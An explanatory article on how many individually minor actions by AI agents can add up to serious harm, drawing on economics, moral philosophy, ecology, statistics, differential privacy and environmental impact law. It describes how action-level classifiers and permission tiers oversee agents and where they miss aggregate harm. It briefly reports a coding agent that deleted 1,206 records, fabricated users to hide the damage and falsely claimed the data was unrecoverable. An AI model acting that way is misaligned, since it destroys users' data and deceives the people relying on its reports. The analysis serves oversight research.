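# Assessing the cumulative harm of many individually minor actions by autonomous agents

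## Why reviewing agent actions one by one can miss their total harm

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a task, with little or no human direction between steps. An agent might search a company's files, edit a program, send a reminder or book a table. Most of these actions are small, and operators (the companies or people that deploy agents and are responsible for them) usually let agents take the small ones without asking anyone. Cumulative harm is the damage that many such actions do together when each alone does too little to matter.

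In the 1960s, economists wrote about minor decisions that add up to harm, and since the 1970s environmental law has tried to deal with the gradual damage such decisions do to marshes, rivers and air. Agents add to the problem by acting faster and in greater numbers. Oversight of agents also examines actions one at a time, so the people responsible for them need another way to catch harm that exists only in the total.

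### How agents get permission to act

Operators can approve most agent actions with little scrutiny because most are mild. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers' agents. A tool call is one use of one tool, such as running a command or sending a message. Claude, Anthropic's own model, scored the risk of each call from 1 (no harm if the action goes wrong) to 10 (possibly substantial harm). The great majority scored low. Automatic meeting reminders, for instance, averaged 1.7. Only 0.8% of the calls looked irreversible, and these were typically emails to customers.

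Those figures are for single actions. The researchers could not reconstruct how the calls formed longer sequences, and a low risk per call is compatible with large total harm or with none.

Because most agent actions are mild, operators sort them into tiers, mainly by severity, meaning how bad the result could be, and reversibility, meaning whether someone could undo it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such scheme for the company's programming agent. The lowest tier holds tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading files or searching text. The next tier covers edits to files inside the user's own project, which the user can inspect and reverse through version control, the software that keeps earlier states of a project. Actions in both tiers run unchecked. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and actions in outside services,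 goes to a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks each action before it runs. Hightower (2026) reported in *Claude Code* that this arrangement had become the product's default by August 2026.

A low-tier action is one that the operator's rules treat as minor enough to go ahead without individual human approval. The main argument for such a tier is that people's attention is limited. When Claude Code asked permission for every command, users accepted nearly all the requests and over time stopped reading them closely. Public bodies make a similar distinction between actions. Joint guidance from several countries' cyber agencies, summarised in Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, keeps human approval for high-impact actions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* has public servants authorise the consequential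 ones. Both imply that other actions can run without such approval.

Action-level review is a check, by a person or a program, that judges one proposed action at a time. Both the user who clicks "approve" and the classifier that replaces that user do this kind of review. It can take in some context. Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and its instructions tell it to treat a chain of joined commands as one action. The product also stops the agent and calls in a human after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. But approved actions don't count toward these limits, however often the agent repeats them.

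### The tyranny of small decisions

The economist Alfred Kahn named the general problem in a 1966 article about markets. His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), a retelling that quotes the article, explains that the train was the only reliable way into the city in all seasons and weather. It was also slow and uncomfortable, so in good conditions people drove, flew or took the bus. Ticket sales fell below what the railway needed, and it closed the line in May 1959, to the dismay of the people who had been travelling by other means.

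Each traveller had decided about one trip, but the railway had to decide about all future trips at once and could go only by total ticket sales. Kahn argued that if a hundred consumers each choose some option x, and the market responds with a large change X, the same consumers might have voted against X if asked. He wrote that the consumer is "victimized by the narrowness of the contexts in which he exercises his sovereignty". Kahn also proposed a test that, unlike ticket purchases, puts the larger question to residents directly, by asking each of them how much he or she would pledge per year to keep the service running. If the pledges exceed what people actually spent on tickets, the closure was to that extent a market failure.

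In *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1982), the ecologist William Odum extended the idea from markets to land. Between 1950 and 1970, the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half their marshland. Nobody planned this. Owners and local bodies converted hundreds of small tracts through separate decisions, and nobody ever decided whether to keep the marshes as a whole. Odum thought the public would probably have chosen to preserve them. That is a guess, since he cites no survey, but his account of how the loss happened does not depend on it.

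The two cases differ in whether anyone added up the small choices, which matters for agents. The railway in Ithaca had the accounts, saw the total and acted on it, while no one tracked the total on the New England coast. Odum wanted stronger decision-making at higher levels of government, but conceded that higher bodies get caught in their own red tape and leave matters to the lower ones by default.

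Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, extends this idea to existential risk. The paper contrasts a sudden catastrophe caused by one very powerful system with an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions weaken institutions until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. Accumulation would be worth worrying about even if it led only to lost clinic hours and overloaded volunteers.

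### What counts as a cumulative effect

The standard American definition of a cumulative impact comes from the Council on Environmental Quality's *Implementation of Procedural Provisions; Final Regulations* (1978). The Council oversaw how federal agencies carried out the National Environmental Policy Act, which required them to study environmental consequences before acting. Its regulations defined a cumulative impact as what one action adds to the effects of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, no matter which agency or person takes them. Such impacts, the Council wrote, can come from "individually minor but collectively significant" actions over a period of time. Caltrans' *Guidance for Preparers of Cumulative Impact Analysis* notes that the federal rules containing this definition are no longer in force. The definition still applies to autonomous agents almost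 unchanged.

"Whoever takes them" is the part that is hard to apply, because reviewers must start from the person, institution, system or resource affected rather than from the actor. *Introduction to Cumulative Effects Analysis*, the opening chapter of a handbook the Council produced in the 1990s, reports that the decisions of more than 400 federal, state and local agencies may affect a single mile of the San Francisco Bay delta. The handbook also says that people often make decisions at a level that does not match the scale at which the effects occur.

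The handbook sorts cumulative effects by whether they come from one action or several, and by whether they add up or interact. For agents, it is more useful to sort them by who holds the records needed to work out the total, which gives four patterns.

One way harm accumulates is through repetition by a single agent, in which case all the evidence is in one log. The handbook's equivalent is a new road through a national park, from which salt drains onto nearby plants year after year. An agent that sends a colleague sixty reminders in a day is a nuisance, even though there is nothing wrong with sending one.

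Harmless steps can also combine into a harmful action, because their effects interact instead of adding up. For example, an agent might write a file and later run it. Both steps are routine, but the file contains commands that wipe a disk. Anthropic instructs the classifier to evaluate the file's contents when the agent tries to run it. That should work when both steps fall within one session, but it gets harder if the steps are days apart or different agents take them. Environmental lawyers use the term "segmentation" for the related practice of dividing one undertaking into parts that reviewers examine separately, so that each part looks minor. The 1978 regulations forbade agencies to avoid a finding of significance that way.

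Harm can also add up across many agents run by one operator. Each agent serves a different customer and keeps its own history, and its task gives it no reason to look at the others. The operator could combine the logs but may never have thought to. The company that supplies the underlying model is often less able to do this. Anthropic reports that it has no reliable way to link separate requests from customers' software into sessions, let alone follow them across a fleet of agents.

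The hardest pattern involves many unrelated operators whose agents all affect the same party. The handbook's example is an aquifer that farms, households and industrial cooling plants all draw down. Every operator's log can be complete and contain nothing alarming. Only the affected party experiences the combined effects, and it may not know that agents caused them.

### An invented example: spare bookings at the clinic

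This example and its numbers are invented. Suppose that 3,000 people each use a scheduling agent to book appointments at the same large clinic. Their plans change often, so each has told the agent to hold some backup slots. Every agent makes four spare bookings a day and cancels them too late for the clinic to offer the time to anyone else. Each cancelled booking leaves a 15-minute gap in a clinician's day.

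The daily loss is

3,000 agents × 4 bookings × 15 minutes = 180,000 minutes = 3,000 hours.

The clinic has 6,400 clinician hours to offer each day. The agents therefore waste 3,000 ÷ 6,400 of them, or about 47%.

Each of the 12,000 bookings would pass if reviewed by itself. A single booking takes up at most a quarter of an hour out of 6,400 hours, about 0.004% of the day's capacity, and clinics routinely absorb missed appointments. The user has explicitly authorised it, and the clinic's own booking system accepts it. The agent can also cancel it, and does. A classifier like Claude Code's would examine the request because it goes to an outside service, but the default block rules that Anthropic describes cover actions such as destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code and tampering with resources that the agent did not create. An agent that makes and then cancels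 its own booking seems to do none of these.

The reversibility test is the weakest part of the review. Cancelling a booking removes it from the calendar but doesn't give the clinician back the 15 minutes. A careful reviewer might well notice this and still approve the booking, because it can waste only 15 minutes.

A ban on speculative bookings would make the reviewer reject all 12,000, and it might be a sensible policy for this clinic. But someone has to know the total waste to judge whether the ban is worthwhile. If 30 agents booked this way instead of 3,000, they would waste 30 hours a day, under half of one percent of capacity, and the clinic might prefer to tolerate it. The reviewer would see an identical booking in both cases, because action-level review does not count how many other agents are doing the same thing.

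The example holds whether one operator runs all 3,000 agents or several hundred operators do. A single operator would have the data to do the sum above. If there were several hundred, each would find a few wasted hours in its own records, and only the clinic could see the empty rooms.

### Permission for operations, harm in outcomes

Huang (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that thousands of valid permissions don't add up to permission for the result because permission and harm sit at different levels. A user describes a task in ordinary language. The permission settings apply to operations, specifying which commands the agent may run, which systems it may touch, and what it must confirm first. The consequences appear in outcomes. Huang writes that a record might list forty-seven approvals without showing what they led to.

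Huang's main illustration is an entrepreneur who spent days building a software prototype with a coding agent from the company Replit. On the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 executives' records, made up four thousand users to cover the damage, and wrongly told him that the data could not be recovered. Huang treats this as the product of a series of unchallenged operations, which is only partly convincing, because deleting 1,206 records is serious in itself and a competent check on that one action ought to stop it. Better review of individual actions might also have prevented another of Huang's cases, in which an Amazon coding tool deleted and recreated a cloud environment and caused a thirteen-hour outage. Such review would not help in the invented clinic case, where no single action is bad, so Huang's distinction fits that case better than the real ones.

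Huang discusses remedies that apply approval to outcomes instead of individual actions. In some software tools, the user now approves a description of the finished product before the agent writes any code. Huang also cites a Google DeepMind proposal that people should give an agent a task only if a program can verify the outcome. Measures like these should help when a series of steps taken for one user drifts away from what that user wanted.

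They would do much less about the spare bookings. Each of the 3,000 users could specify the outcome exactly (a convenient appointment, with the backup slots released on the day), verify it, and be satisfied. The loss falls on the clinic and on patients who looked for an appointment that day and found none. Those patients gave no instructions to any agent, so no approval screen at any level would have shown them anything to approve.

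## The mathematics of adding up small harms

An operator who reviews actions one at a time effectively sets a limit, t, on the harm any single action may do. If agents take n actions and the harms simply add, the total is at most n × t. The rule does nothing to keep the total below n × t, and the total reaches it when every action does exactly the permitted amount of harm. This happened at the invented clinic, where 12,000 bookings wasted 15 minutes each, for a total of 3,000 hours.

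To keep the total harm within a limit L, the operator has to cap the number of actions n or set the harm allowed per action, t, at L ÷ n. With a million actions and a limit of 1,000 hours, t is 3.6 seconds. A rule that strict would stop most useful actions along with the harmful ones, and the operator would have to halve t every time the number of actions doubled.

Risks accumulate in much the same way. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagined nuclear engineers who ignore any chance of one in a million or less. Each reactor component might have a one-in-a-million chance, on any given day, of failing and causing a catastrophe. Across many components, reactors and days, the engineers would soon run that risk a million times without ever accepting a single risk above their limit. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is then 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000,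 or about 63%, and after three million exposures it is 95%.

The bound n × t on the total harm of n actions holds only if no action adds more than t. That is hard to guarantee when damage starts at a threshold or when effects strengthen one another, because the harm each action adds then depends on what else has happened.

### Damage that starts at a threshold

Many systems absorb small burdens up to a point and then fail. Suppose damage B occurs if there are at least T actions. If N actions occur and N is at least T, the average damage per action is B ÷ N. The marginal damage of an action is the difference it makes, given all the others. It equals B if exactly T actions occur, and zero otherwise.

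*Do I Make a Difference?* (Shelly Kagan, 2011) considers a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. The harm is the suffering of the chickens that a factory farm then raises. If 67 customers buy one chicken each in a day, the butcher orders two crates. He would have ordered two if any one customer had stayed away, so no single purchase made a difference, not even the fiftieth, which triggered the second order. The average effect is about three quarters of a chicken per purchase, but the marginal effect is zero. If exactly 50 customers buy a chicken, any one of them could have prevented the order of a whole crate by staying away. The average effect is then one chicken per purchase, but the marginal effect of each purchase is 25. Those marginal effects add up to 1,250 chickens, though the butcher ordered 50.

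A customer doesn't know whether buying a chicken will change the number of crates ordered. Kagan argues that, without special information, the customer should assume a 1 in 25 chance of affecting 25 chickens, which gives an expected effect of one chicken. The crate size doesn't matter, because a 1 in T chance of affecting T chickens always gives an expected effect of one. The purchase will therefore probably make no difference, but that doesn't excuse it. Kagan allows an exception for a customer who knows that exactly 66 others will buy, and therefore that a 67th purchase won't change the order.

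That exception may be much wider than Kagan supposed. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences* (Budolfson, 2018) describes a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. He will print 25,000 the next month only if sales pass 18,000. One purchase would need about a 1 in 5,000 chance of tipping sales over that threshold to have an expected effect of one extra shirt. Given the sales history, the chance is far smaller, so the expected effect is close to zero. In general, the expected marginal damage is B multiplied by the probability that exactly T − 1 other actions occur. This equals the average damage only if the total is about as likely to land next to a threshold as anywhere else.

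Budolfson's point seems right, and it complicates scoring actions by risk. The same request to the same institution does almost no harm when there is plenty of spare capacity, and may do a great deal when there is hardly any. If an operator sets a limit based on average harm, it will be too strict far from the threshold and too lax near it. To judge a request more accurately, a reviewer has to know the institution's current load.

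### Contributions too small to notice

In some cases no single contribution seems to make a noticeable difference, however much has already accumulated. Parfit's best-known example starts with a thousand torturers, each of whom turns a switch on one victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but the thousand turns together inflict severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand victims' machines. Every victim still receives a thousand turns and suffers as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

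Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that these torturers do nothing wrong, and gave two explanations of why their acts are wrong. One is that pain can get worse by an amount too small for the sufferer to notice. Each torturer then inflicts a thousand tiny harms, which add up to as much harm as he used to inflict on one person. The other is that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

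Parfit used a case about thirst to defend the idea of unnoticeable effects. A thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart, which will share it equally among a thousand thirsty men. After the first hundred pints, each additional pint gives every man another thousandth of a pint, too little to notice. Suppose that an unnoticeable change never makes thirst less bad. Then 101 pints relieve the men no more than 100, 102 no more than 101, and so on up to 1,000. A full pint each would be no better than a tenth of a pint, which is plainly false. So either relief can be too small to notice, or "at least as bad as" is not transitive.

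In 1984 Parfit preferred the explanation that appeals to the group because it was less controversial. He withdrew it in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), writing that we never need to appeal to the effects of what people do together.

Kagan finds it hard to believe in unnoticeable pain, and argues that the torturers' case is impossible as described. A victim who is asked "are you in pain?" at each setting of the switch will say no when there is no current and yes after a thousand turns. If every state felt exactly like the one before, the answer could never change. At least one turn must therefore make a difference that the victim can feel, and each torturer runs some risk of making that turn, so the arithmetic from the butcher example applies here too.

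In her reply to Kagan, also from 2011, Julia Nefsky denies that there has to be a precise triggering point. She gives the example of a meter that registers only whole kilovolts while someone raises the voltage a nanovolt at a time. Near one kilovolt, the display may flip at any moment for mechanical or environmental reasons. She argues that it would be a mistake to attribute the flip to the last nanovolt, since the display might have flipped without it. Similarly, a change in the victim's answer need not show that the latest turn made the pain worse.

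Richard Chappell's blog post *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) replies that this argument confuses the latest increment with the one that mattered. If the mechanical fluctuations are held fixed, there is some lowest voltage at which the display would have flipped at that moment, so some increment, perhaps an earlier one, was necessary. Chappell also thinks many supposedly vague harms are graded. It may be vague when a fish stock stops being "healthy", but each fish taken leaves the stock slightly less able to recover. Nefsky's *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* resists this too, pointing out that a tiny change in the cause of a harm need not change the harm. For example, a sea level higher by a trillionth of a metre may not flood anyone's field. *Making a vague difference* (Gunnemyr, 2024) concludes that Nefsky exposes real gaps in Kagan's argument without refuting its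 conclusion, and that the leading theories of vagueness do imply a threshold.

Kagan, Chappell and Nefsky agree that the total harm is bad but disagree about how to assess a single contribution. If Kagan or Chappell is right, perfect estimates of the expected harm from each action would in principle account for the cumulative harm, though they would require information about everyone else's actions. If Nefsky is right, even a perfect estimate could be zero for every action while the total harm kept growing.

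In her paper on climate, Nefsky raises a further difficulty that applies even when the estimates are good. She describes Ms. Lavish, who takes her large car out for fun most Sundays and uses energy freely in many other ways, and Ms. Green, who lives frugally but occasionally drives to the woods to hike. One of Lavish's drives can produce the same emissions and enjoyment as one of Green's. Any rule that judges drives one at a time must treat these two alike, so it either permits all of Lavish's drives or forbids Green's. An allowance over a period would easily distinguish the two women, because how much of it each uses depends on how often she drives.

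### When effects interact

The harms so far have all worked in the same direction and, except at thresholds, added up. Ecologists have tested whether real burdens such as heat or pollution, which they call stressors, do the same. The standard experiment has four groups. *Meta-analysis reveals complex marine biological responses to the interactive effects* lists them for ocean warming and acidification: a control, warming alone, acidification alone, and both.

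Suppose a shellfish grows by 100 units in the control. Warming alone cuts this by 10 and acidification alone by 20. If the two together cut growth by 30, their combination is additive. A loss of 45 would make it synergistic, meaning worse than the sum, and a loss of 20 would make it antagonistic, meaning milder than the sum.

*Interactive and cumulative effects of multiple human stressors in marine systems* (Crain, Kroeker and Halpern, 2008) pooled 171 studies that manipulated two or more stressors in marine and coastal systems. The combined effect was additive in 26% of the studies, synergistic in 36% and antagonistic in 38%. Adding the separate effects would therefore have given the wrong total in about three quarters of the studies, too low about as often as too high. Across all the studies, the interaction was synergistic, but it depended on what the researchers measured. Effects on single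 populations tended to be synergistic, and effects on whole communities antagonistic. The interaction was antagonistic for organisms that make their own food, such as algae, and synergistic for those that eat others.

Later work has cast doubt on how general these shares are. *Reconceptualizing synergism and antagonism among multiple stressors* compares two other reviews, one of which found synergy in over half its studies and the other in only a third. It attributes the difference largely to definitions, since the first review loosely described synergy as effects "greater" than expected, while the second tested effects against a strict sum.

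A simple sum can be a poor baseline for judging whether harms interact. If heat alone kills 60% of a population and a toxin alone kills 60%, the sum is 120%, which is impossible. If the toxin kills 60% of those that survive the heat, the total is 84%. An ecologist who expects a sum would call that result antagonistic, but one who multiplies survival rates would see no interaction. *Concurrent anthropogenic stressors affect plant–soil systems with different plant diversity levels* compares its observations with both models and a third, in which the strongest stressor overrides the rest.

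Studying narrower questions has helped somewhat. *Predominant Non-additive Effects of Multiple Stressors on Autotroph C:N:P Ratios* cites earlier surveys in which the effects of paired stressors were consistently additive or antagonistic in fresh water, while synergy was more common at sea. Griffen and colleagues (2016) found that reviews of one habitat or one pair of stressors give a clearer picture than the broad survey by Crain and colleagues, but that results still vary considerably. They saw few patterns that could be used to predict the effects of a new combination.

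These experiments mostly combine a few sizeable stressors, so 36% is not a reliable estimate of the chance that agents' actions will reinforce one another. But the finding that separate measurements are a weak guide to the combined effect does carry over, and the problem gets worse as the number of actions grows. If 1,000 actions each do 1 unit of harm, and every pair adds 0.01 units through interaction, the separate harms total 1,000 units and the 499,500 pairs add another 4,995. A test of any two actions together would show 2.01 units of harm instead of the expected 2, and most testers would conclude that the harms are additive.

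### How many actions it takes to see a small shift

Summing harms is easy if each one appears in a record. Often, though, a harm appears only as a slight bias in results that vary anyway. For example, an agent that bills clients for working time might make ordinary errors of about 10 minutes in either direction but overestimate by 6 seconds on average. No one could detect that bias from a single invoice.

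The way to find such a tilt is to average many invoices. If the errors are independent and have standard deviation sd, the average of n errors has a standard deviation of sd ÷ √n, known as its standard error. An auditor who wants the shift to stand out by z standard errors needs

shift = z × sd ÷ √n, which rearranges to n = (z × sd ÷ shift)².

Six seconds is 0.01 of the 10-minute standard deviation. At z = 3, a common standard for ruling out chance, the auditor needs n = (3 ÷ 0.01)² = 90,000 invoices. That many gives only a 50% chance of detecting the difference, because the measured average is as likely to fall short of the threshold as to pass it. For a 90% chance, the auditor needs about 183,000. Both figures hold only if the auditor already knows what an honest average looks like, so the baseline problem applies here too.

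By the 90,000th invoice, the agent has overcharged by 150 hours. The total harm before detection is n × shift, or z² × sd² ÷ shift, so it grows as the shift shrinks. Detecting an agent that overcharges by 3 seconds per invoice takes four times as many invoices, by which point it has overcharged by 300 hours. Waiting for statistical evidence therefore allows the most total harm when each individual harm is smallest, provided the agent continues long enough to be detected.

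Independence is the assumption most likely to fail for agents. Thousands of them may run on the same underlying model, receive the same update on the same morning and misread the same form. Suppose that any two errors have a correlation r, however small. The variance of the average is then

sd² × [(1 − r) ÷ n + r].

More data shrinks the first term toward zero but does not change r. With r = 0.0001, the standard error never falls below √0.0001 = 0.01 standard deviations, which equals the shift. The shift can therefore never be more than one standard error, whether the auditor has 90,000 invoices or 90 billion. A correlation of 0.0001 is also far too small to detect in a modest sample.

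If the auditor also has invoices prepared by another method, and the shared disturbance affects both sets equally, subtracting one set's average from the other's removes the disturbance. The auditor then needs about 180,000 invoices in each set at z = 3. But someone has to arrange the comparison in advance, and it fails if the disturbance comes from the agents' own model, because the other method does not use that model.

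### Privacy loss, a total that mathematicians can prove

Differential privacy shows what a dependable running total requires. It protects people whose records are in a database that outsiders may query. The data holder adds random noise to each answer, and a number called epsilon measures how much an answer can reveal about one person. If two databases differ only in that person's record, the probability of getting any given answer from one is at most e^epsilon times the probability of getting it from the other. When epsilon is 0.01, this factor is about 1.01, so a single answer reveals almost nothing about the person.

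Someone who asks thousands of related questions can average out the noise, so the losses accumulate. Under the simplest bound, called basic composition, the factors multiply, so the epsilons add. For 10,000 queries at 0.01 each, the total is the familiar n × t, or 100. The combined factor is then e^100, a number with 44 digits, which is effectively no guarantee.

Advanced composition gives a better one. The privacy loss from a query is partly random. Some answers make it look more likely that a person is in the data and others less likely, so the losses partly cancel and mostly grow with the square root of the number of queries. In exchange the data holder accepts a small probability, delta, that the bound fails. For k queries the total epsilon is at most

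epsilon × √(2k × ln(1 ÷ delta)) + k × epsilon × (e^epsilon − 1).

With k = 10,000, epsilon = 0.01 and delta = 10^-6, the terms are about 5.26 and 1.01, for a total of about 6.3. That is still a loose limit, since e^6.3 is over 500. A data holder who limits total epsilon to 1 must stop after 100 queries under basic composition and 337 under advanced composition.

Both bounds hold even if the questioner chooses each query after studying the earlier answers. No combination of queries can exceed them, so they rule out by proof the kind of synergy that ecologists have to look for by experiment. Few other harms have such a theorem. The square-root saving does not apply to most of them either, because it relies on losses that partly cancel, and harms such as wasted hours only add up.

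The proof also assumes that one ledger covers every query about a person. Suppose ten hospitals hold records on the same patient, and each keeps its own privacy budget of 1. Even if every hospital stays within its budget, basic composition only guarantees that the patient's total loss is at most 10 when someone combines their answers. The permitted factor rises from e, about 2.7, to e^10, about 22,000. If the hospitals treated entirely different patients, each patient's loss would stay within 1. The loss has to be totalled for each patient, but each hospital's ledger covers only its own queries. Without knowing how many institutions hold a patient's data, nobody can state a bound on that total.

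### Choosing the limit and the grouping rule

Composition theorems show how to divide a limit on total harm among many actions, but not how to choose the limit. Whether a privacy budget should be 1 or 6 depends on what the research is worth and how badly exposure would harm the people in the data. If damage has an unknown threshold, the limit needs a safety margin, whose size depends on who bears the consequences of setting it too high or too low. Someone must also choose the period the limit covers, because a budget that resets every January permits ten times as much over a decade as a single budget of the same size. Adding different kinds of harm requires an exchange rate, and no formula determines how many unwanted reminders equal an hour of a nurse's time.

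Whether a total reveals harm depends on how the actions are grouped. Suppose 100 operators each send 50 requests to one office that can handle fewer than 4,000. The total for each operator is only 50, but the office receives 5,000 requests and is overwhelmed. Grouping by affected party reveals this harm, but it doesn't settle which operators should have held back.

Parfit tried to answer that kind of question by defining the group that does a harm as the smallest one whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. This definition excludes bystanders, but it gives no single answer when there are more contributors than the result needs. Parfit saw this in the case of five people who stand on a platform to raise a lift that four could have raised. At the office, withdrawing any 1,001 of the 5,000 requests would have prevented the overload, and the definition doesn't determine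 which 1,001 form the group. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, asks why an act that makes no difference belongs to the harmful set. She notes that Parfit later admitted that his principles excluded the acts he wanted them to cover.

An office can still protect itself by cutting every operator's requests by the same fraction, or by accepting requests in order of arrival until it is full. Either rule keeps the total below 4,000, but the two rules burden different people.

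## How cumulative impact assessment works and why it often fails

Environmental law has a procedure called cumulative impact assessment. Before approving a project, an agency estimates the project's effects in combination with those of everything else that affects the same places and people. A river can't count or turn away what reaches it, as an office can with requests, so the agency has to work out how much the river already bears, who is adding to the load and how much more it can take. Anyone overseeing large numbers of AI agents faces a similar task, and environmental agencies have about fifty years of mostly disappointing experience with cumulative assessment.

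*History of the Cumulative Effects Analysis Requirement Under NEPA* (Schultz, 2012) traces the American requirement for cumulative effects analysis to the debates before Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act. In 1969 Senator Henry Jackson, the Act's main sponsor in the Senate, complained that government made important environmental decisions in "small but steady increments" that repeated the mistakes of earlier decades. Courts developed the idea in the 1970s, and the Council on Environmental Quality wrote it into regulations in 1978. *Trends, issues and insights in cumulative effects assessment* lists similar rules adopted by Brazil in 1986, Mexico in 1988 and New Zealand in 1991.

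### The eleven steps

For almost two decades, American agencies had a duty to assess cumulative effects but no official method for doing so. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1997) provided one, in a handbook with eleven steps in three stages. Analysts first decide what the study will cover (scoping), then describe the affected environment, and then determine the consequences.

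Scoping takes four steps. Analysts identify the cumulative effects that matter, choose the geographic area, choose the period, and list the other actions that affect the same resources. A resource can be a trout fishery, an ecosystem or a human neighbourhood.

The handbook illustrates these choices with a proposed power plant upstream of a place where trout spawn. A mine already operates in the area, a logging company plans to cut timber, and there is farmland nearby. The analyst first maps the area the plant would affect and lists the resources inside it, including the trout, then finds out how far each resource extends beyond that area. The largest of the resulting areas usually becomes the study area. Next, the analyst looks for other actions whose effects reach the same resources. The mine and the logging count because they affect the spawning ground, but the farmland doesn't because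 its sediment enters the river further downstream.

An ordinary project study covers the period until the project's own effects fall below the level that the agency calls significant, which might be five years for the plant. The remaining effects can still combine with those of other projects later, so the Council told analysts to look further ahead where this might happen. It also warned them against long lists of trivial issues, and against letting an agency whose project does little damage to wetlands decide by itself that wetlands are unimportant.

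In the second stage, analysts describe how each resource responds to change and how much stress it can withstand. They then describe the stresses already acting on it and compare them with any legal limits. Finally, they define a baseline, the condition against which they will measure change. For the trout, this could mean finding out how much silt the eggs tolerate, how much the mine already puts into the water, and how many fish there are now.

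In the last stage, analysts trace causes to effects, estimate the size of the total effect and judge whether it is significant. If it is, they change the project or add alternatives to it. The eleventh step is to monitor what happens after the decision and adjust. Analysts often have to go back a stage. For example, if they add the mine to the power plant study, they must also consider chemical pollution.

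In *A Systematic but Not-Too-Complicated Approach to Cumulative Effects Assessment* (2002), Senner, Colonell and colleagues, mostly consultants working in Alaska, turned the steps into a form that staff could fill in. They used versions of it for the renewal of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline's right-of-way and for a review of commercial fishing. The form has a separate table for each resource under each version of the project. The rows list the project's predicted effects, and the columns list outside influences, including past actions, planned actions and natural events. Two final columns record whether a cumulative effect is likely and whether it would be significant.

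In a hypothetical example, a company wants to build a gravel road across a wetland. The road would block the shallow water that flows over the ground, flooding one side and drying out the other. Taken alone, this is a small local problem. The column for other actions shows that roads to five other sites would block the same flow and leave several artificial ponds within 100 hectares. Analysts then judge the combined effect by the same threshold they applied to the single road. Most of the work goes into finding out which actions belong in that column, and the arithmetic after that is trivial.

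The Los Angeles Harbor Department's *Berths 226-236 Everport Container Terminal Improvements Project Draft EIS/EIR* (2017) assessed a plan to improve one container terminal in a busy port. It found that the project would make a "cumulatively considerable" contribution to a significant cumulative impact under federal law in five of the resource areas it examined: air quality, wildlife and other biological resources, greenhouse gases, road traffic and noise. This means that in each area the total effect from all sources is significant and the project's contribution is large enough to count.

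The department also compared the proposal with alternatives, as the tenth step requires. Three of them would contribute to the same five problems to varying degrees, and a fourth would have no impact under the federal test. Decision-makers could see which versions of the project added least, but the federal Act didn't require them to choose one of those. As Schultz explains, the Supreme Court has read the Act as a law about procedure. An agency must study and disclose the environmental effects of its decision, but it may then choose the more harmful option.

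### Why analysts start from the affected party

The Council on Environmental Quality told analysts to begin with the resource and ask what is happening to it, whereas engineers planning a power plant naturally begin with the plant and ask what it will do. In the trout example, an analyst who drew a circle around the plant would have included the farm, which is irrelevant to the trout, and might have missed a mine further upstream.

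Administrative boundaries cause similar mistakes. The Anacostia River watershed, mapped in the handbook, crosses the borders of several local governments. Each manages a part of the watershed, and none of those parts matches the area in which the pollution mixes.

An analyst who starts from the resource can also work out how much disturbance is too much. According to the handbook, effects accumulate when a second disturbance arrives before the resource has recovered from the first. Suppose a stream needs three years to clear the silt from one logging operation. The silt builds up if logging happens every two years, but not if the same logging happens every five. An analyst can't tell these cases apart by examining a single operation. The recovery time is a property of the stream, just as the hours left to fill were a property of the invented clinic and not of any one booking.

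No agency can examine a project's effects on everything, so someone still has to choose which affected parties to study. The Council advised extending the study until the resource is no longer significantly affected or the people concerned lose interest. This advice works better for a well-known fishery than for a resource that nobody pays attention to.

### What auditors found in finished assessments

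Most American projects get only a short preliminary study, called an environmental assessment, which the agency uses to decide whether the project's effects might be significant. If they might be, the agency prepares a full environmental impact statement, with more rigorous analysis and more public involvement. The Council put the typical yearly totals at about 45,000 assessments and 450 statements. Agencies are therefore most likely to miss cumulative harm in the assessments, which cover projects already judged probably minor.

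According to the handbook, McCold and Holman (1995), in *Cumulative impacts in environmental assessments*, checked how 89 of the short studies, announced by agencies in the first half of 1992, treated cumulative impacts. Fifty-four did not mention them. Another eight asserted that there were none, and five that they were insignificant, without evidence or analysis. The other 22 included some discussion, but only three covered every resource that the project affected. Seventeen of the 22 considered only actions similar to the one proposed, so a study of a timber sale might count other timber sales but leave out a nearby mine.

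Burris, Knox and colleagues (1997) stated their conclusion in their title, *Cumulative impacts are not properly addressed in environmental assessments*. *Documentation of cumulative impacts in environmental impact statements* (Cooper and Canter, 1997) examined the longer documents and made basic recommendations. It said agencies should address cumulative impacts for each relevant resource, summarise them, give reasons for calling any of them insignificant, state the study's boundaries in space and time, and describe the methods used. Without this information, readers cannot check the conclusion.

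These audits all date from the year the handbook came out or earlier, when agencies could plausibly claim to be confused about the requirements. Schultz quotes the researcher Michael Smith as saying that in the 1990s there was no clear definition of what an analysis should cover and no proper procedure for preparing one. Senner and colleagues thought that practice improved "somewhat" after the handbook appeared.

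Two later studies suggest that the improvement was limited. Schultz's *The U.S. Forest Service's analysis of cumulative effects to wildlife* compared legal standards with practice on a single National Forest. Her wider research on the Forest Service used agency documents and interviews, and found that analysts relied on habitat measurements. Habitat is much easier to add up than animals, since maps show how many hectares of forest remain. But roads, hunting or disease can eliminate a species from a forest even when most of the forest remains.

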